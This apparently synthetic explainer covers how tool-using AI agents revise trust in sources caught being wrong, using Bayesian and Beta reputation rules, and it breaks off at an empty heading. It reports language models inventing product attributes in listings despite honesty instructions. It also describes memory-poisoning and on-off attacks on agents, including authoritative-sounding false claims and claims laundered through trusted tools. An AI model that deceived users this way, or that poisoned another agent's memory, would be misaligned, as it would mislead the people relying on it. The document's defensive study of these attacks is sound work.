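# How tool-using AI agents should revise trust in a source caught being wrong

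## What happens when an agent finds that a source was wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and uses it to decide what to do next. Much of what an agent tells its user therefore comes from other sources, and some of it is false. Trust revision is how the agent should decide, after noticing an error, how far to lower its trust in the source and what would justify raising it again. The problem is older than AI agents. Computer scientists faced it when they designed reputation systems for online marketplaces, philosophers faced it in the theory of testimony, and game theorists and security researchers have studied versions of it.

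One public example comes from the 2026 US midterm elections. Ben Torres Ezrick alone controls The Ballot Brief, a website about candidates and races that consists largely of AI-generated text. Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post tested how often chatbots drew on the site and published their report on 30 October 2026. According to their figures, as quoted in Werdmuller (2026), *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, OpenAI's ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. Anthropic's Claude at first used established voter guides from nonprofit organisations.

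The Post also found many mistakes on the site. One entry credited Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this error in an answer to the reporters. Another entry merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into a single profile. The site also listed the wrong committee jobs for several members of the House of Representatives.

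*Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations of the site fell sharply once the Post raised the issue, and that Copilot's fell after the story ran. Claude's citations rose, and in the Post's second round of tests it frequently linked to the site it had earlier passed over.

These movements may have causes other than a change in a model's trust. An engineer may have removed the site from a list by hand, or a search index may have reordered its results, and in neither case would the model have revised its opinion of the Ballot Brief. A chatbot can also use a page without citing it. The figures are therefore not enough to show three policies on trust, one strict, one slow and one perverse.

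### Four steps between an error and a changed habit

An agent that responds sensibly to a wrong source has to do four separate things: detect the falsehood, decide who is to blame for it, re-estimate the source's reliability, and decide how to act the next time it encounters the source.

Even within this case, some errors are much harder to detect than others. An agent can expose the Husted error by comparing the date the bill passed with the date the senator took office. The merged Garcia profile is harder to catch because each fact in it may be true of one of the two men, and an agent that doesn't know there are two has no reason to look for a mistake. An agent can also wrongly judge a correct claim to be false because its own information is outdated.

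People most often skip the step of working out where an error came from and what kind of fault it was. A user who catches the Husted error in Copilot's answer will naturally blame Copilot, although the Ballot Brief published it first and may have taken it from the language model that generated its text. In other cases the page is right and the chatbot has garbled it. Two readers of the same newspaper report disagree about the motive behind the site. Chua sees no malicious intent. Werdmuller thinks that Ezrick set out to influence chatbots, and is worried that Ezrick's last job was chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video service that Werdmuller describes as far-right. The mistakes look more like careless assembly than propaganda, because a merged profile or a wrong committee post does little to help any party, but this is an inference from a handful of examples.

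Carelessness is a much less plausible explanation in another case from the same week. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, described sites of unknown origin that posed as local newspapers and targeted important House races. ChatGPT included them in its responses, while Google's products avoided promoting them. An agent that finds a false sentence on such a site should lower its trust in the site more than it would if it found the same sentence on the Ballot Brief, because the disguise is already evidence that whoever runs the site intends to deceive.

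To re-estimate a source's reliability, an agent needs to know how many claims were checked to find the errors, which a list of mistakes doesn't show. Ten errors mean an error rate of 10% if a hundred claims were checked, but 0.1% if ten thousand were. The checking is also rarely random. Reporters who suspect a site start with the entries that look odd, so the error rate among the claims they check will tend to be higher than the rate for the whole site. An error should also mainly reduce trust in claims of the same kind. A site that confuses committee assignments may still have every polling date right, particularly if it copies the dates from an official list.

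The agent then decides how to treat the site next time. It can drop the site or keep citing it. It can also follow the site's references and cite the official record instead, look for a second source on the points where the site has failed before, or pass the claim on with a warning. Two agents that agree on exactly how often the site is wrong may reasonably choose differently.

### Where a track record comes from

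A source here means anything that gives the agent information, whether a web page, an API or another agent. These three kinds of source differ in the past behaviour that an agent can learn from.

For a web page, the record usually attaches to the site, since the agent may never see the same page twice. Few of a site's claims get a definite check, so most of the evidence is indirect. Chua proposes that developers write down the steps a determined fact-checker takes and have an agent follow them. The agent would check when the site was founded, the size and credentials of its staff, which sites it links to and which link to it, whether it has a corrections policy, and what others have written about it. Companies such as NewsGuard, which scores news sites for reliability, already do some of this. These signals describe the publisher but don't show what share of its claims are true. Unreliable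 sites can also imitate them. In Chua's account, the chatbots gravitated to sites like the Ballot Brief simply because those sites provided citations, so the models were selecting for structure when they needed reliability.

An API (application programming interface) is a service that answers a program's queries in a fixed format, for instance with exchange rates or flight times. A record of an API's accuracy can build up quickly, because an agent may call the same API hundreds of times in a day. The agent's operator can log every tool return, the content that comes back from a call, and compare it with a second provider's data or with what later happened. But the entries in this record may not be independent evidence, since one stale database can produce a hundred wrong returns. A single software update can also start or end the problem overnight.

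An agent's record of another agent comes from the tasks they have done together and from third-party reports. This record is the easiest of the three to lose track of, because an operator can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name, or keep the model and give it a new name with no history. An agent can also tailor what it tells a partner to what the partner can check, which a static page cannot do.

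An agent that begins every task with an empty memory needs a record of its sources' past accuracy stored outside the model, in a memory file, the operator's logs or a registry that several agents share. Without one, the agent can judge a source only by what it has seen in the current session, which may be one error and four or five claims it never checked.

### Reliability, trust score and reliance

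Everyday talk of "trusting" a source runs together three things that the rest of the argument has to keep apart.

A source's reliability is the actual probability that a claim of a given kind from that source is true. If 92 of every 100 committee assignments on a website are correct, the website's reliability on committee assignments is 0.92, whether or not anybody knows it.

A trust score is the agent's current estimate of how often a source is right. An agent that has checked five assignments on the site and found two of them wrong might hold a score near 0.6. If the site's true accuracy is 0.92, the low score reflects bad luck with a small sample rather than a mistake in the agent's reasoning, and a good update rule will bring the score towards 0.92 as the agent checks more assignments.

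Reliance is the decision to act on a claim without checking it. It depends on the agent's trust score for the source, the harm an error would do, and the time or money a check would take. Suppose the score is 0.9, so the agent expects one claim in ten to be false, and a check always finds the truth but takes time or money equivalent to 1 unit of harm. If a wrong committee assignment in casual conversation would do 5 units of harm, the expected harm from not checking is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the agent should rely on the source. If the same assignment is going into a leaflet for every household in a district, where an error would do 200 units of harm, the expected harm is 20, so the agent should check, even though it trusts the source just as much.

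An outside observer can see the agent's behaviour but not the reasons for it. If ChatGPT stops citing a site in answers about elections, it may trust the site less, or its developers may have decided that such answers need more caution whatever the source.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Most of the rules in this debate are either applications of Bayes' rule or deliberate departures from it. The rule gives the change that a new piece of evidence should make to a probability, and it is simplest when written in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 in favour of a claim mean one chance that it is true for every four that it is false, a probability of 1/5. For a claim that comes from a source, the rule reads:

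odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (probability that the source makes the claim if it is true ÷ probability that the source makes it if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more likely the source is to make the claim if the claim is true than if it is false.

An agent might want to know whether a certain senator sits on a committee with 20 members. It has a source with a known reliability of 0.9 on yes-or-no questions about committees, whether the correct answer is yes or no. There are 100 senators, so before the agent consults the source, the odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The source answers yes. It would do so with probability 0.9 if the senator were a member and 0.1 if not, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The new odds are 9 to 4, a probability of 9/13, or about 69 percent.

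A head count gives the same 69 percent, not the 90 percent many people expect. If an agent asks the source about all 100 senators, the source will answer yes for 18 of the 20 members and, mistakenly, for 8 of the 80 others, so 18 of its 26 yes answers are true. The source is still right 90 times in 100 overall, because most of its answers are correct noes. Reliability is an average over many claims, and a claim that was unlikely to begin with deserves less belief than that average suggests.

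A second source can supply the rest of the evidence. If another site, with a reliability of 0.8, also answers yes, its likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and the odds rise from 9:4 to 36:4, or 90 percent. This multiplication is valid only if the two sources' errors are independent. If the second site copied its answer from the first, it adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 69 percent. This happened to anyone who read the Husted claim on the Ballot Brief and then checked it with Copilot, which had copied the claim from there.

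In the committee example, the agent knew how reliable the source was and was unsure about the senator. After a caught error, meaning a claim that the agent has judged false, the agent is unsure about the source instead. The same rule applies, but the hypotheses are now about the source, such as that it is right 95 percent of the time, that it is right 70 percent of the time, or that somebody has taken it over. The agent needs to know how probable each hypothesis was before the error and how probable the error is under each, both of which the committee example gave. The rival positions differ largely over what these probabilities should be and whether an agent can work them out in the middle of a task.

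### Two costs and five positions

Every rule for revising trust has to balance two risks. An agent that forgives too easily will be misled again, while one that forgives too little falls into excessive distrust, rejecting or rechecking sources so much that it loses more than it saves. For every 100 claims, dropping a source that is right 95% of the time avoids five false claims but also discards 95 true ones. This is worthwhile if an equally good source is available, but not if no other source covers the subject.

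The harm from rejecting true claims is easier to overlook than the harm from accepting false ones. A false claim in an answer may embarrass someone and become known, as the Husted error did, but a true claim that an agent rejected leaves no trace. An agent that has stopped consulting a source also won't find out that the source has improved. Some of the loss falls on third parties. Chua observes that lists of approved sites favour long-established, well-known publishers over newcomers, including accurate ones. A manipulator can also cause either harm deliberately, by earning trust in order to abuse it or by making an honest rival look wrong.

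Five positions on how to strike the balance recur in the literature, and experiments on working agents in 2025 and 2026 have begun to test the assumptions behind these positions.

- An agent should count each error as one observation among all the others, usually with a Beta distribution (a curve that spreads belief over the possible values of a source's reliability), so that one mistake in a long good record changes little.
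- Trust should fall quickly after an error and return slowly, because a source that can win it back cheaply can also afford to betray it repeatedly.
- The size of the fall should depend on why the source was wrong, since the same false claim means one thing from a careful source that slipped and another from a deceptive or compromised one.
- Agents should put their effort into checking the claims that matter and give up trying to keep an accurate score for every source.
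- Agents should pool what they learn about sources, because a single agent seldom meets the same source often enough to judge it alone.

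## The case for counting one error as one observation

The mildest way to revise trust after a caught error is to add the error to the source's record and recompute the average. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) gave this idea its standard form in *The Beta Reputation System*. They were writing about online auctions, where strangers trade across borders and a lawsuit can cost more than the goods. They considered most reputation systems of the time "intuitive and ad hoc". eBay, for example, subtracted negative ratings from positive ones, so a seller with 100 good sales and 50 bad ones had the same score as a seller with 50 good sales and no bad ones. Jøsang and Ismail wanted the score to be the probability that the next transaction would go well.

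### Deriving the rule

The rule needs two assumptions. First, the source has a fixed reliability p, so each of its claims is right with probability p, regardless of whether the others are right. Second, before the agent has any evidence, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior).

A source with reliability p produces a particular sequence of r right and s wrong claims with probability p^r × (1 − p)^s. Bayes' rule makes the agent's belief in each value of p proportional to this number, and the resulting curve is a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The trust score is the average value of p under the curve:

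trust = ∫ p × p^r (1 − p)^s dp ÷ ∫ p^r (1 − p)^s dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and both have the form ∫ p^a (1 − p)^b dp, which equals a! b! ÷ (a + b + 1)! for whole numbers. Substituting and cancelling leaves

trust = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

The agent starts as if it had already seen one right claim and one wrong one, so with no evidence the score is 1/2. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven right claims and one wrong one give a score of 8/10.

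Suppose a source has made 50 right claims and then makes its first error. Its score falls from 51/52 to 51/53, or from 0.98 to 0.96. The score of a source with only two right claims falls from 3/4 to 3/5, or from 0.75 to 0.60. The same error lowers the second score about eight times as much.

An error lowers trust less after fifty successes than after two because the longer record is much stronger evidence against low reliability. A source that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions gets two in a row right one time in four, so two successes leave that possibility open, and an error then makes it a good deal more likely. The same source would get fifty in a row right about once in 10^15 attempts. Even a source with a reliability of 0.9 gets through fifty claims without a mistake only about once in 200 attempts. After fifty successes, the agent therefore assigns almost all its probability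 to high levels of reliability, at which an occasional error is normal. A score of 0.98 already means that the agent expects about one error in fifty claims.

An error has a more lasting effect under this rule than the small drop suggests. The source with the long record needs 51 more right claims in a row to get from 0.96 back to 0.98, while the source with the short record needs three to get back to 0.75. An error and a right claim each add one to the count, but the agent already expects a trusted source to be right, so another right claim raises the score very little.

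The best argument for the rule is accuracy. If its two assumptions hold, no other estimate from the same record has a smaller expected squared error. An agent that counts every error ten times as a precaution will, over a long record, give a source with a reliability of 0.95 a score of about 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.66. Suppose a wrong claim does 5 units of harm and checking a claim takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. The true expected harm of relying on the source is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the agent should rely on it. At a score of 0.66, the expected harm appears to be 1.7, so the agent checks every claim, each time spending the equivalent of 1 unit to avoid an expected 0.25. More evidence won't correct this excessive distrust, because the bias comes from counting each error ten times.

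Defenders of counting argue that an agent should apply caution when deciding whether to rely on a source, not when setting its trust score, so 0.96 need not be too generous for a source that has just been wrong about something important. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) gives the example of a person who refuses to climb down a worn rope in a fire drill but uses it in a real fire, though their estimate of the rope's safety is the same both times.

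### Deciding what to count

The formula leaves two matters to the agent or its operator: what to assume beforehand, and what to enter as an observation.

A uniform prior is an odd starting point for a national statistics office, because it gives the office's first figure an even chance of being wrong. Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, replace it with a base rate a, the reliability one would expect of such a source before any evidence, and a weight C, roughly the number of observations that this expectation is worth:

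trust = (r + C × a) ÷ (r + s + C)

Setting a = 0.5 and C = 2 recovers the original rule. With a = 0.9 and C = 10, an error after two right claims lowers the source's score from 0.92 to 0.85. The same error lowered it from 0.75 to 0.60 under the uniform prior. Much of the steep fall in the short record therefore came from assuming so little about the source at the start. Jøsang and Haller suggest using a community's average score as the base rate for newcomers.

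An observation needn't count as exactly one. Jøsang and Ismail let an operator weight feedback by the value of the transaction, so that many trivial successes can't build a strong reputation. They also let a partly satisfactory result add half a point to both the positive and negative counts. This loses information, since five perfect reports and five useless ones then produce the same score as ten mediocre reports. Jøsang and Haller avoid the problem by keeping a separate count for each grade of quality, using the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

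A system can also keep a separate count for each subject. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that scores each agent separately in each domain and never falls back on an overall average. An agent with an excellent record in coding starts at 0.5 the first time it makes a medical claim. The drawback is that each score then rests on fewer observations. In *MDForge* (2026), for example, expert agents vote on a planned molecular simulation before it runs, and each expert's Beta score depends on whether its vote fits the result. A single task yields at most five usable trials, too few for the score to settle. The score can only keep the system from giving a plainly unreliable expert the same say as the others.

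For high-stakes decisions, the shared-memory system replaces the average with the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval (the Wilson bound). One error lowers the score of the source with fifty right claims from 0.93 to 0.90, and the score of the source with two from 0.34 to 0.21. The agent is therefore wary of sources it hardly knows, without having to count any error more than once.

A language model also doesn't have to do the arithmetic. In the negotiation experiments of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the model reads the transcript and counts the events that are evidence for or against trusting each party, and ordinary code turns the counts into a Beta score. An operator can inspect the counts and recompute the score by hand. But the model still decides what counts as an error, so any misjudgement affects the score.

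### Letting old evidence fade

Under the plain rule, the order of events makes no difference. Jøsang and Ismail show why this is a problem using an example of 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. The rule gives 26/52, or 0.5, even though the last 25 transactions all went wrong.

Their remedy is a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1. Before adding each new observation, the agent multiplies both r and s by λ. An observation k steps old has weight λ^k, and the weights of a long record add up to 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − λ). This sum, the rule's effective memory, is 10 observations when λ is 0.9, 50 when λ is 0.98 and 100 when λ is 0.99. With λ at 0.9, the record of 25 good and 25 bad ratings ends at 0.14.

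Forgetting also limits how high trust can go, because evidence can't build up beyond the effective memory. With λ at 0.9, a source that has never been wrong can't score above 11/12, or 0.92. One error lowers the score to 0.83, a much larger drop than the one from 0.98 to 0.96. The error's effect fades, though, and after twenty more correct claims the score is back at 0.91. A low λ therefore makes an agent's trust fall sharply after an error and recover quickly.

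In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) give an example with the decay factor λ set to 0.5, where five successes followed by one failure leave the trust estimate just under 0.5. Without decay, it would be 0.75. They cite an earlier suggestion to set λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which the source's behaviour stays the same, but point out that nobody had said how to estimate m. For an API that an agent calls 100 times a day and whose provider updates it once a month, m might be about 3,000. An agent that checks only two of a website's claims in a year has no basis for choosing a value.

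Evidence can also lose weight over time, and two designs from 2026 handle this differently. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* moves the score itself towards 0.5, covering half the distance in 30 days. After a month of silence, a good agent's score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, but a bad agent's rises from 0.2 to 0.35. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, shrinks both Beta parameters in the same proportion, so the score stays the same but rests on less evidence. If the parameters behind a score of 0.98 have shrunk to a tenth of their size, the next error lowers the score to 0.82 instead of 0.96. This seems the better design where some sources are dishonest, because they can't raise their scores by staying silent, although once the parameters have shrunk, a single correct claim will raise a bad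 score a lot.

### Unknown and known to be mediocre

An agent that has never met a source gives it a score of 0.5. It gives the same score to a source that has been right 50 times and wrong 50 times. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, keeps these cases apart with a system called subjective logic, which describes an opinion by three numbers that add up to 1:

- belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
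- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The trust score is belief plus the base rate times uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, this equals the Beta score, so the earlier arithmetic still holds.

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Trust score | Score after one more error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claims | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 right | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
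| 50 right | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 50 right, 50 wrong | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An error cuts the unknown source's score by a third but barely changes the mediocre source's. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) calls the two conditions vacuity, when evidence is missing, and dissonance, when it conflicts.

When two sources have equal scores, Jøsang ranks the less uncertain one higher. He cites Daniel Ellsberg's finding that most people, given an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, would rather bet on red than on black. Preferring the less uncertain source may do no harm in a single decision, but an agent that expects to need a source many times has a reason to try the more uncertain one. That source may turn out to be excellent, whereas one that has been mediocre over a hundred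 observations probably won't.

Distinguishing a distrusted source from an unknown one helps an agent see where another check would be informative, but it matters less when the agent has to decide what to believe now. In Jøsang's courtroom example, three witnesses testify to the same thing with equal confidence. The judge trusts the first, distrusts the second and knows almost nothing about the third. She ends with a belief of 0.81 in their claim, nearly all of it due to the first witness. The distrusted witness adds nothing, and neither would an entirely unknown one.

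### A test in agent memory

Good records of sources are useful only if they improve an agent's other beliefs. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested when they do, using a memory system called Nous. For each fact, such as a person's employer, Nous stores a probability for every candidate answer and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when a new claim arrives. The size of the update depends on a reliability figure attached to the claim.

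Singh first tested Nous on three conversations, with 385 questions, from LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Replacing the Bayesian update with a crude rule that the newest claim always wins did not hurt performance. The full system scored 69.62 and the crude version 72.46 when a language model graded the answers, and they scored 36.77 and 36.27 on a strict word-overlap measure. Few of the questions involved contradictory claims, and Nous had been giving every claim the same reliability.

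A simulation without any language model isolated the second cause. When all claims had the same reliability figure, Bayesian updating predicted the current value correctly in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 73.5 percent for the newest-claim rule. When the figures varied and matched the sources' true reliability, Bayesian updating was correct in 100 percent of cases, the newest-claim rule in 74.3 percent, and choosing the most frequent claim in 48.2 percent.

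Singh then had a language model estimate the reliability of each claim from its wording. The model gave confident statements 0.95 on average and hedged ones 0.23. The test had 60 short scenarios of five kinds, in which a fact was stated, contradicted or changed. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Scenario | Newest claim | Most frequent claim | Language model reading all statements | Bayesian with reliability estimates |
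|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with noise | 42 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Claims of conflicting reliability | 25 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Clean change | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| False claims confident, true ones hedged | 42 | 50 | 17 | 0 |
| Average of the first four | 67 | 46 | 90 | 100 |

The perfect scores are largely due to the design, because Singh wrote the first four kinds of scenario so that confidence went with truth. In the fifth kind, it didn't, and the Bayesian memory got every answer wrong.

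An attacker can choose to sound confident. When Singh phrased a false claim in an authoritative style ("Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified"), the estimator gave it a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped each claim's reliability according to its provenance, the channel through which it reached the agent. A claim from a low-trust channel could score below the cap if it sounded doubtful, but never above it.

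In the simulated attack, four trusted claims had established a fact, and an attacker then sent between 1 and 50 false claims through a channel with a reliability of 0.2. Singh ran 400 trials for each combination. The newest-claim rule and the memory that relied on wording replaced the fact every time, even after a single false claim. A majority vote kept the fact after three false claims but not after ten. The capped memory always kept it, even after fifty.

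The defence resists false claims because the agent treats a claim from an unreliable channel as evidence against the answer it asserts. When there are two candidate answers, a claim with a reliability of 0.2 multiplies the odds of that answer by 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter, so each false claim makes the agent more certain of the truth. This fits Singh's finding that the defence held for channels with a reliability of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

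Under the same arithmetic, a true correction from a distrusted channel counts as evidence against what it says. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent on average, and to 21 percent in the noisiest scenarios. Jøsang's treatment of distrusted witnesses suggests a milder rule, under which claims from such a channel have no effect. That would stop the flood and also keep true corrections from counting against themselves.

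The cap failed when the false claim passed through a tool the agent trusted and took on the tool's higher rating. Attack success returned to 100 percent, and dropped to zero only when the claim kept the low rating of its original channel. Singh assigned the channel ratings by hand and did not build a system to track origins through real tools. The main effects, including the wrong answer after a legitimate correction, also appeared in a small coding assistant working on one repository.

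Singh's results support giving each source its own reliability figure, since Bayesian updating brought no benefit without one. They don't show that a Beta score would be a good figure, because the figures came from wording and fixed channel ratings, and Nous never learned from its sources' past errors.

### When the source chooses its moment

The case depends on a source making errors at a steady rate and not choosing where they fall. ElSalamouny and colleagues note that many researchers regard a fixed probability of success as a serious limitation. They compare it with a hidden Markov model, in which a source moves between unseen states, each with its own error rate. For example, a faulty software update could move an API into a state with a higher error rate. Six errors in a row would suggest such a change, while six errors scattered over a year would not, but without forgetting, both records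 give the same Beta score. A forgetting factor helps with such changes as long as they are rare compared with the number of observations.

It helps much less against a source that plans its errors. Suppose a source gives fifty right answers to trivial questions and then lies about something on which 40 units of harm depend. At a score of 0.98, the agent puts the expected harm at 40 ÷ 52, or about 0.8, which is less than the 1 unit it would lose by checking. It relies on the source and loses 40. The source's score falls to 0.96, low enough that the agent would check the next claim of that importance, but after 28 more right answers to trivial questions the agent will rely on it again. After each further lie, the source needs about 40 more right answers to reach that point.

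The agent's score in this example is accurate, since the source is right about 97 or 98 percent of the time, but the source is wrong every time it matters. Jøsang and Ismail knew of a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales, and the deal fell through only because the buyer became suspicious. Jøsang and Ismail observe that a reputation can be "cashed in". Researchers call doing this repeatedly an on-off attack, and it is the main argument for letting trust return slowly.

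Recent evidence from language models is less damaging to counting than this example might suggest. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of ten agents on competition mathematics problems while three agents tried to mislead the group, in some runs after building up a reputation. Beta counting did best of the seven existing methods tested, with 54.37 percent of answers right. The paper's own method, which also examined each current answer before weighting it, reached 61.95 percent. Its lead over the best existing method was almost the same when no agents were attacking, so most of the gain probably comes from examining the current answer.

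Jøsang and Ismail had already proposed weighting observations by value, which protects the agent from the source that lies after fifty trivial answers. If each trivial answer counts as 1/40 of an observation, fifty of them raise the score only to 0.69, so the agent checks the claim on which 40 units depend. But fifty correct trivial answers from an honest source also count for little more than one observation.

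## The case for losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly

Some sources lie only about the claims that matter. The usual response is an asymmetric rule, which lowers trust more for an error than it raises trust for a correct claim. Defenders of the rule accept a less accurate trust score if it leaves sources worse off for lying.

### The on-off attack

The attack runs in a cycle:

1. The source answers honestly until its trust score is so high that the agent stops checking claims that matter.
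2. The source tells a lie that is worth a lot to it.
3. The agent discovers the lie and lowers the score.
4. The source answers cheap questions honestly until the score is back where it was, and then lies again.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, use the term con-man attack for a source that repeatedly lies and then answers honestly until it regains its old score. They describe each cycle by the number of honest answers this recovery takes. Under the Beta rule, a source needs nine right answers for each lie to stay at 0.9. A source that has already given fifty right answers can delay even those nine, because one lie still leaves its score at 0.96.

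Trust can recover quickly after an attack. In a simulation in *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019), a processor had a trust value of 0.8165 after five honest tasks. Its trust fell sharply when it attacked, but was back at 0.8045 after four more honest tasks.

An agent could stop the attack by never forgiving an error, but honest sources also make mistakes. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) describes this problem in video streaming, where users' computers pass pieces of a video to one another. Poor connections damage some pieces by accident, so most trust systems tolerate some bad ones, and an attacker exploits that tolerance. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) points out that any scheme that lets honest parties recover from temporary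 errors also gives more chances to an attacker who can pass off attacks as such errors.

### How long an exclusion has to last

Suppose a source earns g in every period in which the agent relies on it, whether in fees, advertising or influence. A lie brings a one-off extra gain V. The agent discovers the lie and stops relying on the source for k periods, after which the source can start again. Income one period from now is worth δ times as much to the source as income today, where δ is below 1 because the source is impatient or because the relationship may end. The exclusion then costs the source

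gδ + gδ² + … + gδ^k = gδ(1 − δ^k) ÷ (1 − δ)

and lying doesn't pay if V is less than this sum. With g = 1 and δ = 0.95, the exclusion has to last as follows:

| Extra gain from the lie (V) | Shortest exclusion that deters it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 periods |
| 10 | 15 periods |
| 15 | 31 periods |
| 18 | 58 periods |
| 19 or more | none |

The table ends at 19 because gδ ÷ (1 − δ) = 19 is the value today of all the future income the source can expect from the agent, which is the most it can lose if the agent stops trusting it. The agent therefore has to limit what it trusts any one source with, for instance by asking for independent confirmation of every claim that would be worth more than 19 to falsify. This limit is hard to set exactly because V is the source's gain, and the agent usually sees only its own possible loss. For example, a false dosage in a medical answer could do enormous harm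 without earning anyone any money.

The ceiling of 19 also assumes that the agent catches every lie. If it catches half of them, the expected loss halves and the ceiling falls to 9.5. If the source can come back under a new name (whitewashing), it loses no more from being excluded than it does from getting the new name.

A source must also notice the penalty and connect it with the lie. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that wrote product listings for competing merchants. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product attributes in 63 to 80 percent of listings, despite instructions to be honest. They invented far fewer once doing so reduced their sales. But this depended on a short note that was added after rounds in which a merchant's rating had fallen. It reminded the model to watch its reputation and sales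 and to reconsider what might have hurt them.

Many of an agent's sources will never be deterred by the prospect of losing its trust. A website's owner cannot see the trust score that one agent keeps privately, and losing one reader matters little to them. Lowering trust quickly is still useful because it protects the agent from the source's next lie.

### A rule that falls faster than it rises

An agent can lower a source's trust score after an error and stop relying on the source until the score recovers, rather than exclude it for a fixed term. A simple asymmetric rule adds a(1 − t) to the trust score t after a correct claim and multiplies t by b after an error. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, each correct claim closes a twentieth of the gap to full trust, while each error halves the score.

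Suppose the agent relies only on sources that score at least 0.9, and keeps checking one claim per period from each source below that. If a source with a score of 0.9 lies, its score drops to 0.45, and it needs 34 right claims in a row to return. By the exclusion formula, being excluded for 34 periods deters a source from lying for any gain below 15.7. The Beta rule requires only nine right claims, which deters lying only for gains up to 7.0. A long record doesn't make the drop smaller, because the asymmetric rule stores only the current score.

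*TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005), a reputation framework for networks without a central authority, reaches a similar result by a different method. It was a response to participants who oscillate "between building and milking reputation". Its trust value combines recent behaviour, past behaviour and the difference between them, with declines weighted more heavily than improvements. Suppose the weights are 0.5 each for recent and past behaviour, 0.1 for improvements and 1 for declines. A source that has slipped from 0.9 to 0.5 then scores 0.30, and one that has improved from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.74. A plain average would give both 0.70.

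Designers sometimes call a rule "resistant" to the on-off attack if trust falls faster than it rises. The 2014 scheme for video streaming uses this definition, requiring that a run of bad pieces lower a peer's trust more than an equally long run of good ones raises it. Salehi-Abari and White showed that this guarantees little. They analysed an older rule with the same recovery term, a(1 − t), and proved that an attacker can exploit it indefinitely. The number of honest answers needed to recover from a lie depends only on the rule's two settings, so it is the same for the hundredth lie as for the first. The same is true of the rule that halves the score, where every lie told at 0.9 takes 34 right answers to recover from.

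How serious a penalty it is to require 34 right answers depends on how hard they are to produce. A human seller needs weeks to complete 34 honest sales, but an automated source can answer 34 trivial questions correctly in a few seconds, at almost no expense. For such a source, the agent should measure recovery by elapsed time or the value of the claims rather than their number.

### What the rule does to an honest source

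An asymmetric rule also punishes honest mistakes. Let an honest source have an error rate e, and let m be its average trust score after a long time. One more claim must leave that average unchanged, so

m = (1 − e) × (m + a(1 − m)) + e × b × m

and solving for m gives

m = a(1 − e) ÷ (a(1 − e) + e(1 − b))

With a = 0.05, b = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the average score is 0.0475 ÷ 0.0725, or about 0.66, although the source is right 95 percent of the time. The average equals the true reliability only if a = 1 − b, which makes the rule symmetric. Here 1 − b is ten times a, so the average is the same as when an agent counts every error ten times under the Beta rule.

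| True reliability | Long-run average trust score |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.29 |

The rule still ranks sources in the right order, so an agent that only has to choose the best of several loses little. The rule works less well when the agent compares a score with a fixed threshold. No source can score above 0.5 just after an error, and it then needs at least 32 right claims in a row to reach 0.9. If a source has an error rate of 5 percent, its last 32 claims are all right less than a fifth of the time, so an agent with a threshold of 0.9 would check or refuse this excellent source in more than four periods out of five. A competitor could easily make this worse by making the source look wrong (bad-mouthing).

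The agent can avoid part of the problem by keeping two scores. It can use a Beta score to decide how probable a claim is, and a separate, asymmetric score to decide whether to accept the source's claims without checking them. Its beliefs then stay accurate, but the honest source still loses most of its access.

### Penalties that grow with each error

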